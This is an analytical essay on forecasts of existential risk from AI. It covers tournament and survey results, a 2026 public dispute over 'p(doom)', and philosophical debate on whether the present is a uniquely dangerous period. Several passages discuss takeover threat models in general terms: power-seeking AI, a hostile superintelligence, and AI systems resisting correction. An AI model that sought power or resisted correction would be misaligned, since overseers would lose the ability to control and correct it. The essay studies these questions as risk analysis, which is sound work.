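According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. That is true in percentage points, but as a ratio, their estimates of extinction risk differed almost as much for nuclear weapons (sevenfold) as for AI (about eightfold). Their estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe differed only twofold, and Forecasting Research Institute staff suggest that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war.

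Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Some of this correlation is reasonable, because AI could make both nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely. But participants also seem to have brought a general attitude to all the questions, such as how much weight to give events that have never happened. If so, the experts' higher estimate for AI reflects both their temperament and their knowledge of AI.

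Selection could produce the same pattern, because experts willing to spend months debating human extinction may not be typical of their professions. Readers discussing the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

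The format of written comment threads may also partly explain why participants failed to agree. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting so long for comments that the reasoning was no longer fresh. Another had wanted to set up calls, finding written threads a poor way to learn what the other side was assuming.

Participants mostly made familiar arguments about whether an AI could kill everyone and whether it would have any reason to. The most and least worried largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, and disagreed mostly about what would happen after the next few years. This makes the argument hard to settle within that time.

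### How the short-run AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved. The three named tests cover competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY).

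| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. But both overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue.

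AI researchers made the same kind of mistake. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked them in October 2023 when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their combined forecast gave an even chance within 27 years. About three years later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Alpöge guided the approach, so AI did not solve the problem entirely alone, but the forecast still looks far too slow.

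### What the misses imply about extinction

The results can help readers decide how far to shift their trust from one group to the other. On the olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6/2.3). Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1 on questions of that kind. The ratios for the other three questions are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2, and multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1.

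That multiplication is valid only if the questions are independent. These four all depended on the same surprise, which was how quickly language models improved after 2022. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The real shift is therefore much nearer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1, and it concerns who had the better sense of AI progress.

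FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how pessimistic they were about long-term risks such as extinction.

A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much depends on timing. Respondents were asked to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly.

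| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, whether or not AGI arrives | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have been about four times as high, but still only a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what AGI would do. Grace and colleagues found something similar among AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, but the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

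In 2022, however, most people would have taken "AGI by 2070" to mean decades of preparation. The superforecasters then put only a 1% chance on Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts put 9%. If a faster arrival makes a safe transition less likely, AGI in 2029 is more dangerous than AGI in 2065, and the 1% in the table is too low for the earlier arrival people now expect. The superforecasters' 0.38% is best read as what careful generalists thought before ChatGPT. They would probably give a higher figure today, but the resolved questions don't show that it should be 10%.

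### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The largest survey on the subject is the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, cited earlier on AGI dates. Its respondents had all recently published at leading AI venues. Randomly chosen groups each answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
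|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no end date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no end date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The 38% figure often quoted alongside these comes from a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Respondents had to assume that such AI would be built and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The range of 38% to 51% is therefore the spread across four different questions, not a margin of error.

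The top and bottom rows of the table can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, but its median probability was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years didn't change the median, which suggests that many people were picking a round number to mean "unlikely but worrying".

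Wording can distort estimates far more than that. In a related study of college graduates, FRI found that estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of very unlikely events with their odds. An FRI employee thought specialists would be less affected because most already had a view. That seems right, but a critic in the same discussion replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an estimate completely.

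Nonresponse could also have skewed the results. Grace and colleagues contacted 18,459 researchers, and 15% responded. If researchers who gave at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 23% to 35% instead of 38% to 51%, which is still a sizeable minority of the field. The survey team tried to prevent this bias by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no sign of a large bias where they checked.

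A 2025 event at Harvard illustrates strong selection. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience answered a slightly altered version of the first question before the talks. Their median was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. Two years of AI progress may account for part of the difference, but most people who go to an event on AI risk already worry about it.

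The same difficulty makes it hard to tell which experts are best informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. They may be less concerned because they don't know the arguments, or people who find the arguments unconvincing may not go on to study them. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

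In Grace and colleagues' survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The survey is good evidence that serious worry is common among people who build AI, but it is a poor measure of the risk itself and is now three years old.

### Newer panels

In the largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT consulted 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers over several rounds. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

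| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, business as usual | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are much higher than the tournament's, but both sets could be correct because "catastrophic" meant something much milder here. An event would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or certain intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation. COVID-19 killed more than ten times the number of people needed to qualify. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, and its AI experts gave that a 0.35% chance by 2030.

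Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because some events would fit more than one category. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

The right-hand column may be the most useful result. The experts expected ordinary precautions to nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, although each had to imagine what the precautions would be. Even with these precautions, no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

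FRI has set up LEAP, a standing panel of experts on AI progress. It surveys the panel every month and publishes a report on each survey, according to its project description, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Repeated surveys avoid one problem with the 2022 tournament, whose forecasts predate ChatGPT and have not been updated. They will also show how specialists respond when AI progress surprises them. The panel's short-run forecasts can be scored within a year or two, but its views on extinction will remain as hard to score as anyone else's.

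### The September 2026 dispute

Until September 2026, few people outside the field had heard of "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's probability that AI will bring disaster. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, resigned in a public post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 115 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as people discovered that researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more. People who quote a p(doom) often don't say which disaster they mean, or by when.

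Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the reply that caused the most alarm. He agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", Fortune reported. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

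Hubinger named an outcome and a period, so his figure is easier to compare than most. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2050 was 1.1%. Hubinger gave at least nine times that for a much shorter period. He had seen four more years of progress, including models that outsiders have not seen. But people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to take jobs in alignment, and working with others who share that belief may reinforce it.

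Coxon and Hubinger seem to have meant what they wrote, although critics of AI companies have long suspected that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Coxon left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Hubinger is head of alignment science, and a company would hardly want customers to hear from someone in that role that it didn't know how to make its next product safe. This is evidence that the two were sincere, but not that they were right.

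A more serious criticism is that such a number has no scientific basis. Hubinger was giving a personal opinion, not a company forecast. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements" and that many serious researchers give far lower figures.

### Can anyone test these probabilities?

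Forecasts of extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, we can count how many were wet. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Survival would be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. Suppose that in 2022 you gave equal credence to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.6%, so you should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

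Hubinger's figure is a little easier to test because it is larger and covers a shorter period. But someone who gave equal odds to that figure and a risk of 0.1% would be only about 53% confident in the lower one after getting through the decade.

Critics are right that these probabilities are not measurements, but they are not all equally arbitrary. Some are incoherent, as the AI researchers' answers about loss of control were, and anyone can detect that without waiting for the outcome. Others depend on claims that can be checked before the outcome is known. If someone gives a low estimate because they expect AGI to be 50 years away, they should revise it if AGI arrives in five. Someone whose high estimate relies on AI systems resisting correction should lower it if much more capable systems keep accepting correction when they could avoid it.

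Breaking an estimate into parts shows where such evidence would count. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, put the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%. According to Hadshar, he began with four claims:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with the relevant abilities (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
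4. Some of them will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true, and multiplying them gives about 14%. Including the further steps from enormous damage to existential catastrophe lowers the probability to 5%.

The method shows both the reasoning and how easily the answer changes. Raising each of the four figures by 15 percentage points turns the 14% into 33%, and lowering each by 15 turns it into 4%. Few people could confidently rule out 25% or 55% in place of Carlsmith's 40%. Published estimates vary even more. The lowest that Hadshar collected, from a writer named Fodor, was 0.0005% by 2120. Ord's estimate for the same period was 10%, which is 20,000 times as high.

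### Do decisions need a number?

Defenders of these estimates usually argue that governments and companies must act despite the uncertainty, and that any decision implies some view of the odds. A government that does nothing about AI, for example, is behaving as though the risk were low or beyond its power to reduce. Stating a figure at least lets other people challenge that view.

That defence works best where most estimates in the range would lead to the same choice. After the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the main risks to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. The only exception came in the later of two surveys, when superforecasters were asked how they would divide $50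 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. They put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

A rough calculation suggests why the estimates matter less than one might expect. Suppose the world has eight billion people and a $1 billion safety measure reduces the risk of extinction from AI by 1% of its original level, whatever that level is.

| Estimate of extinction risk from AI | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
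|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | $3,300 |
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.4 million | $420 |
| 10% (the low end of Hubinger's figure) | 8 million | $125 |

American government agencies generally consider it worth spending more than $10 million to prevent one expected death. On these assumptions, the measure would cost far less than that per death prevented under any of the three estimates, so it would be justified whichever was right. Even at 0.0005%, it would be worthwhile, at $2.5 million per death prevented.

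That last result should make people suspicious. If a risk of one in 200,000 justifies the spending, then almost any story about the end of the world that someone can't rule out might justify it too. The weak point is the assumption that the measure works. Nobody has shown that a particular audit or research programme would cut the risk by 1%. If it had no effect, the money would be wasted at every estimate in the table, and it could even add to the risk, for example by giving a company false confidence in a dangerous model. Most of the argument over p(doom) concerns the first column, but someone deciding how to spend $1 billion would often learn more from evidence about how much the measure reduces the risk.

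Governments can avoid some of this by putting the burden of proof on developers. Drug regulators require manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug is safe before it can be sold, so they don't need to estimate the chance that an untested drug will kill people. A similar rule for AI would not require choosing between Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters'. But somebody would still have to decide how much evidence was enough, and a rule meant to stop a system with a one-in-a-million risk would have to be much stricter than one meant to stop a system with a one-in-ten risk.

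## Is the present a uniquely dangerous period in history?

The present is uniquely dangerous only if existential risk is both high now and higher than it was in the past or will be in the future. The comparison with the past is easier, because humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk can have been. No similar evidence limits future risk, so people who call the present uniquely dangerous are partly predicting how risky later centuries will be.

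### From technological adolescence to the precipice

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known version of this idea in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many planets, life evolves, an intelligent species discovers science, and it soon has the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what they do with that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In the film of his novel *Contact*, an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived this stage, their "technological adolescence".

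Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely during this dangerous time, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserts this in his books without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk, Parfit gave a large asteroid as the simplest example of something that might end human history, and thought nuclear war probably could not.

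In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord dates the dangerous period from 1945, the year of the first atomic bomb. According to *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022), Ord holds that nuclear weapons raised the human-made risk of extinction above the natural risk for the first time. Yet he attributes most of today's risk to AI and engineered pandemics, which were hardly conceivable in 1945. He starts the period when people first gained some power to end their own history, though he thinks the greatest danger came decades later. Someone who believed that civilisation would always recover from a nuclear war could share Ord's view of the present but start the period much later.

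In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied Sagan's idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. This country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use it to kill, or a dictator might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or change the world faster than people could cope with.

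Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good. He describes AI as the "hardest and final challenge" for a species that has already survived nuclear weapons. The word "final" implies that no danger as great will follow.

The metaphor of adolescence rests on the same assumption, because adolescents normally become adults. *If now isn't the most influential time ever, when is?*, Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, reports that the philosopher James Lenman has questioned this way of thinking. The present is humanity's childhood if humanity lasts another million years, but its old age if humanity dies out tomorrow.

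### Risk now and risk later

The time of perils hypothesis claims that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives. The evidence for the first claim comes from what nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI could do. The second claim needs separate evidence, and the usual reason for believing the first counts against it, because if new technology has made the world more dangerous, newer technology could do so again.

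High risk cannot last, but this is not enough to derive the second claim from the first. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 1-in-9,000 chance of surviving another 5,000 years. A period of such high risk must therefore end fairly soon, but it could end with extinction.

### Why high risk can make the future less valuable

The difference between the two claims affects how much a reduction in risk is worth. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked this out with a model that Ord had developed. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*, and that extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe. The reasoning has four steps:

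1. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*. Adding up the value of every century, weighted by the chance of reaching its end, gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the whole future.
2. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*.
3. If they survive, they gain this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
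4. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and these two effects exactly offset each other. The table shows this for a 10% cut.

| Risk in every century | Increase in the chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Expected gain |
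|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad developed the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023), which tests whether other assumptions would change the result. Under most of them, high risk weakens the case for reducing risk even further. Cutting the risk by one percentage point, instead of by a fraction, is worth 0.05*v* at a starting risk of 20% and 0.5*v* at 2%. If later centuries are more valuable, with the hundredth worth 10,000 times as much as the first, a 10% cut is worth 4.5*v* at a risk of 20% but nearly 50,000*v* at 0.2%. Even cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would gain only about 0.56*v* if it started at 20%.

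A gain of 0.1*v* is still enormous by ordinary standards, since it equals the value of ten years of life for all humanity. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty. He accepts that some safety measures might be worth their cost for the benefits to people alive today alone.

Vanderbilt University's headline *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is therefore a little misleading. In Thorstad's model, optimism makes reducing the risk more valuable but does not itself reduce it.

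### What a safer future would add

The result changes if the risk later falls. Suppose it is 20% this century and 20% next century, and then drops to 0.1% a century for good. A 10% cut in this century's risk again raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. But survival is now worth much more:

- this century is worth *v*;
- the next is worth 0.8*v*, because there is an 80% chance of surviving it;
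- the safe future is worth 999*v* to anyone who reaches it, or 799*v* after allowing for the 20% risk next century.

These add up to about 801*v*, and 2% of that is about 16*v*. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the safe future is worth only 99*v* and the gain falls to about 1.6*v*. If the risk stays at 20% forever, the gain is 0.1*v*, as before. People can achieve the same thing this century in all three cases, but its value varies 160-fold depending on what happens after the next century.

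Thorstad calculated the gain for longer dangerous periods too:

| Later risk, per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. The bottom row's figure of 0.01% a century is more plausible than it may look, because it is Ord's estimate of the risk from all natural causes. Total risk would be about that low if people had almost eliminated the dangers they created.

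Arguments about the astronomical value of the future usually assume that the risk of extinction will become extremely low. For humanity to have even a one-in-ten chance of surviving another billion years, that risk could average no more than about one in four million per century. To reach that level, people would have to become much better at preventing both natural and human-caused disasters.

### Would people become wiser or richer?

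Sagan expected the danger to last until humanity's wisdom caught up with its power. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity as it matured. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom would grow so much or how that growth would reduce the risk so greatly.

He takes unity as an example. The government of a country with 5% of the world's population already has about a twentieth of the reason to prevent extinction that a world government would have, so uniting the world could strengthen that reason only about twentyfold. If the risk fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1%, cutting this century's risk by 10% would gain only 1.6*v*.

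That calculation probably understates what cooperation could do, because risk need not fall in proportion to people's motivation to reduce it. For example, an enforceable agreement between two rival AI developers might greatly reduce the risk without making either of them care more about it. But Thorstad is right that hoping humanity will grow wiser does not explain how such agreements would come about. Existing agreements can also lapse, as New START did.

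Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason for optimism in 2020. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while a catastrophe would cost them more. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk at any time is proportional to

*C*^ε / *H*^β

where *C* is consumption, *H* is the output of safety work, and ε and β describe how strongly each affects the risk. If both equal 1, and consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, the risk halves. Under suitable conditions the risk rises for a time, peaks and then falls towards zero, as some economists think pollution does in countries that grow rich.

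Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but raises three problems. First, consumption does not drive the risks that worry people most. For example, an AI company could train a far more dangerous model in a year when consumption hardly grew. Second, safety research can create new dangers, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Third, the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. I would give this last problem extra weight, because the model describes what a rational world would do and gives little reason to think that ours will do it.

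### Would settling space help?

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space, and Elon Musk gives survival as a main reason for settling Mars. A settlement there would escape an asteroid that hit the Earth, but natural disasters contribute very little to most high estimates of existential risk, and people can reduce the risk from them without leaving Earth. MacAskill puts the chance of a collision with a large asteroid at about one in 100 million a year, and notes that astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across.

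Settlements would help more against an engineered disease. Colonists on Mars would live behind airlocks and might hear of an outbreak months before it could reach them. If a pandemic had a 20% chance of wiping out each of three settlements, and those chances were independent, the chance of it wiping out all three would be 0.8%.

The chances would be far from independent if the threat were a hostile superintelligence, because it could send machines or software wherever people could send spacecraft. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could stop a system that had already taken over the Earth. He accepts that distance might protect people once they had settled many stars, but he expects settlement on that scale to take thousands of years. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity would almost certainly have died out by then.

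### Could aligned AI end the dangerous period?

AI itself might make the future safe. Nick Bostrom has suggested that superintelligence could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other existential risk. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of both papers because he thinks it raises too many questions.

The researcher Carl Shulman has described how advanced technology could make civilisation hard to destroy. Cheap sensors, physical barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Local factories would let cities recover if world trade collapsed. Aligned AI systems would block attacks by misaligned ones, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks the world would keep changing until it reached some stable arrangement, and would then stay there.

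This is the only proposed reason that could plausibly cut the risk to almost nothing within a century or two. But it depends on AGI, the greatest danger of the period, so people would have to solve alignment first. The stability that Shulman describes is also dangerous, because machines that could enforce a treaty for a billion years could enforce a dictator's laws for just as long, creating what Ord calls a "world in chains". To end the dangerous period safely, people would need an arrangement that prevented catastrophes but still let later generations correct its mistakes.

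Thorstad also doubts that superintelligence of the necessary kind will arrive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he criticises the idea that an intelligence explosion would quickly make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this idea rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading defenders, including Bostrom, have not overcome the reasons to doubt it.

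Recent progress weakens this objection more than any of his others. AI now does a measurable share of the research at leading companies, and METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to it. Neither fact shows that growth will continue through several orders of magnitude. But Shulman's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because superintelligence that arrived after fifty years of steady progress could still end the dangerous period within a century.

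Faster AI progress does little to answer the other objections. It could bring self-sufficient space settlements sooner, but a superintelligence could still follow people there. It is also poor evidence of growing wisdom, since AI's judgement still lags behind its technical skill, a gap similar to the one between power and wisdom that worried Sagan.

AI would speed up the sources of danger as well as the defences. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring rapid advances in biology, and worries that attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable or hungry for power. He hopes that trustworthy AI would help people foresee and prevent such problems, but accepts that this is "not guaranteed". If a civilisation made a century's discoveries in a decade, it might face several new dangers before it had dealt with the first.

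### How likely does a safe future have to be?

In Thorstad's model, reducing risk has low value only if people can be nearly certain that lasting safety will never come. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls after two centuries to one in a million per century. In the second case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would gain about 16,000*v*. Even after multiplying by the 1% chance, the expected gain is about 160*v*.

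Shulman thinks the chance of reaching a robust state is above 50%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's more cautious view that it would be overconfident to call humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years.

Thorstad has replied that even a small probability needs a supporting argument, because few quantities rise sharply, fall almost to zero and then stay there forever. He adds that cutting risk now would be worth much less if later safety were imperfect. If the later risk were usually 0.1% but returned to 20% for one century in every hundred, the gain from a 10% cut now would fall by about two-thirds, from 16*v* to between 5*v* and 6*v*.

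His critics answer that the low risk of the past makes a low risk in the future less surprising. Anyone who thinks the risk is high now already believes that it rose sharply from a low level, and it is not obviously stranger for the risk to fall again than to stay high forever. A weakness of this comparison is that people in the past were safe from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses only because they did not know how to make them. Future people are unlikely to forget, so they would have to be safe for a different reason.

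Some critics also argue that the estimated risk should fall as humanity survives, even if the true risk stays the same. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39% per century, which averages 20%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the true risk is almost certainly 1%, and the estimate falls to about 1.3%. So an estimate of 20% now need not mean 20% in a thousand years, but this does not support the claim of an astronomical gain. The risk is constant in both cases, so a 10% cut is worth 0.1*v* in each and therefore on average. The gain becomes large only if humanity can reach a state that is actually safer than its present one.

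The argument therefore depends on how much probability to give to very safe futures, and nobody has good evidence about that. Thorstad has shown that high risk this century is not enough to make reducing that risk astronomically valuable. But his critics are right that ruling out a safer future would take unusual confidence, particularly now that superintelligence looks closer than it did in 2022.

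### Are people today the most influential ever?

MacAskill uses a different argument to question whether the present is special. He defines a time's influence as the expected good that someone could do then by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. He then examines the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

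His first argument is about what to believe before looking at the evidence. If people settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion future people. Someone picked at random from them would have a one-in-a-million-trillion chance of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion future people, the chance would still be one in 100 million.

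Only very strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a ratio of about three. The case for a time of perils rests on informal arguments about events that have not happened.

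He also thinks the claim should make people suspicious of their own reasoning. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the pack probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history may have made a mistake, perhaps because current events are easier to notice than past or future ones. Over 2,200 years ago, the adviser Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but few people today would call that the decisive moment for humanity's future.

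MacAskill's second argument is that people's influence over the future has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of most existential risks and accepted slavery. That person would have done more good by leaving money to people today than by spending it. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, perhaps people today should also leave money to later generations. Money that earned 5% a year above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

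MacAskill takes two counterarguments seriously. The first is that people still live on one planet, where a small group can affect everyone. The second is that technology is advancing unusually fast, so this generation is more likely than most to come across an invention that determines the future. Growth of even 2% a year can't last 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to support an economy 10^19 times the size of today's. He finds these good reasons to think the present unusually influential, but not to think this century more influential than the next few.

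The second counterargument has become stronger since he wrote. MacAskill and Moorhouse later argued that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. If it does, this generation may live through more decisive inventions than any before it, and perhaps more than any after.

### Replies to MacAskill

Mogensen objects that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called the present a hinge because humanity's survival was in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live, and therefore that humanity survives. If people knew that this version was true, they would know that extinction was not going to happen this century and would have no reason to work on preventing it.

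Mogensen shows that the obvious fix, assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, breaks the calculation. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N*, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, *N* is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the starting probability. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The probability is still low, and most of it comes from futures in which the most influential people have few others to influence. But it depends heavily on the risk of extinction, so using it to work out that risk would be circular.

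Ord has a different reply, which is that people who live early are more likely to be the most influential. Extinction or a permanent takeover by one set of values can happen only once, so early generations are more likely to live before it happens. MacAskill agrees that early people may have more influence, but thinks this claim needs specific evidence. He adds that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people very likely lived in the past.

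Mogensen also criticises the argument from growing influence. Past people shaped everything that came later, including the opportunities people have today, so in the ordinary sense they had more influence than people today. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by excluding the good that people do through investment. But he counts recruiting more altruists as investment and work to change a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen finds no clear principle behind the distinction.

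### Why low influence would not mean low risk

Other critics have pointed out that anyone who holds to MacAskill's starting probability must believe either that the preventable risk this century is close to zero or that humanity will almost certainly not have a long future. If people today could prevent a serious danger and so secure a vast future, they could affect nearly everyone who will ever live, which the starting probability makes almost impossible. Yet people cannot learn whether a particular virus is lethal or a particular AI system will accept correction by counting possible future people.

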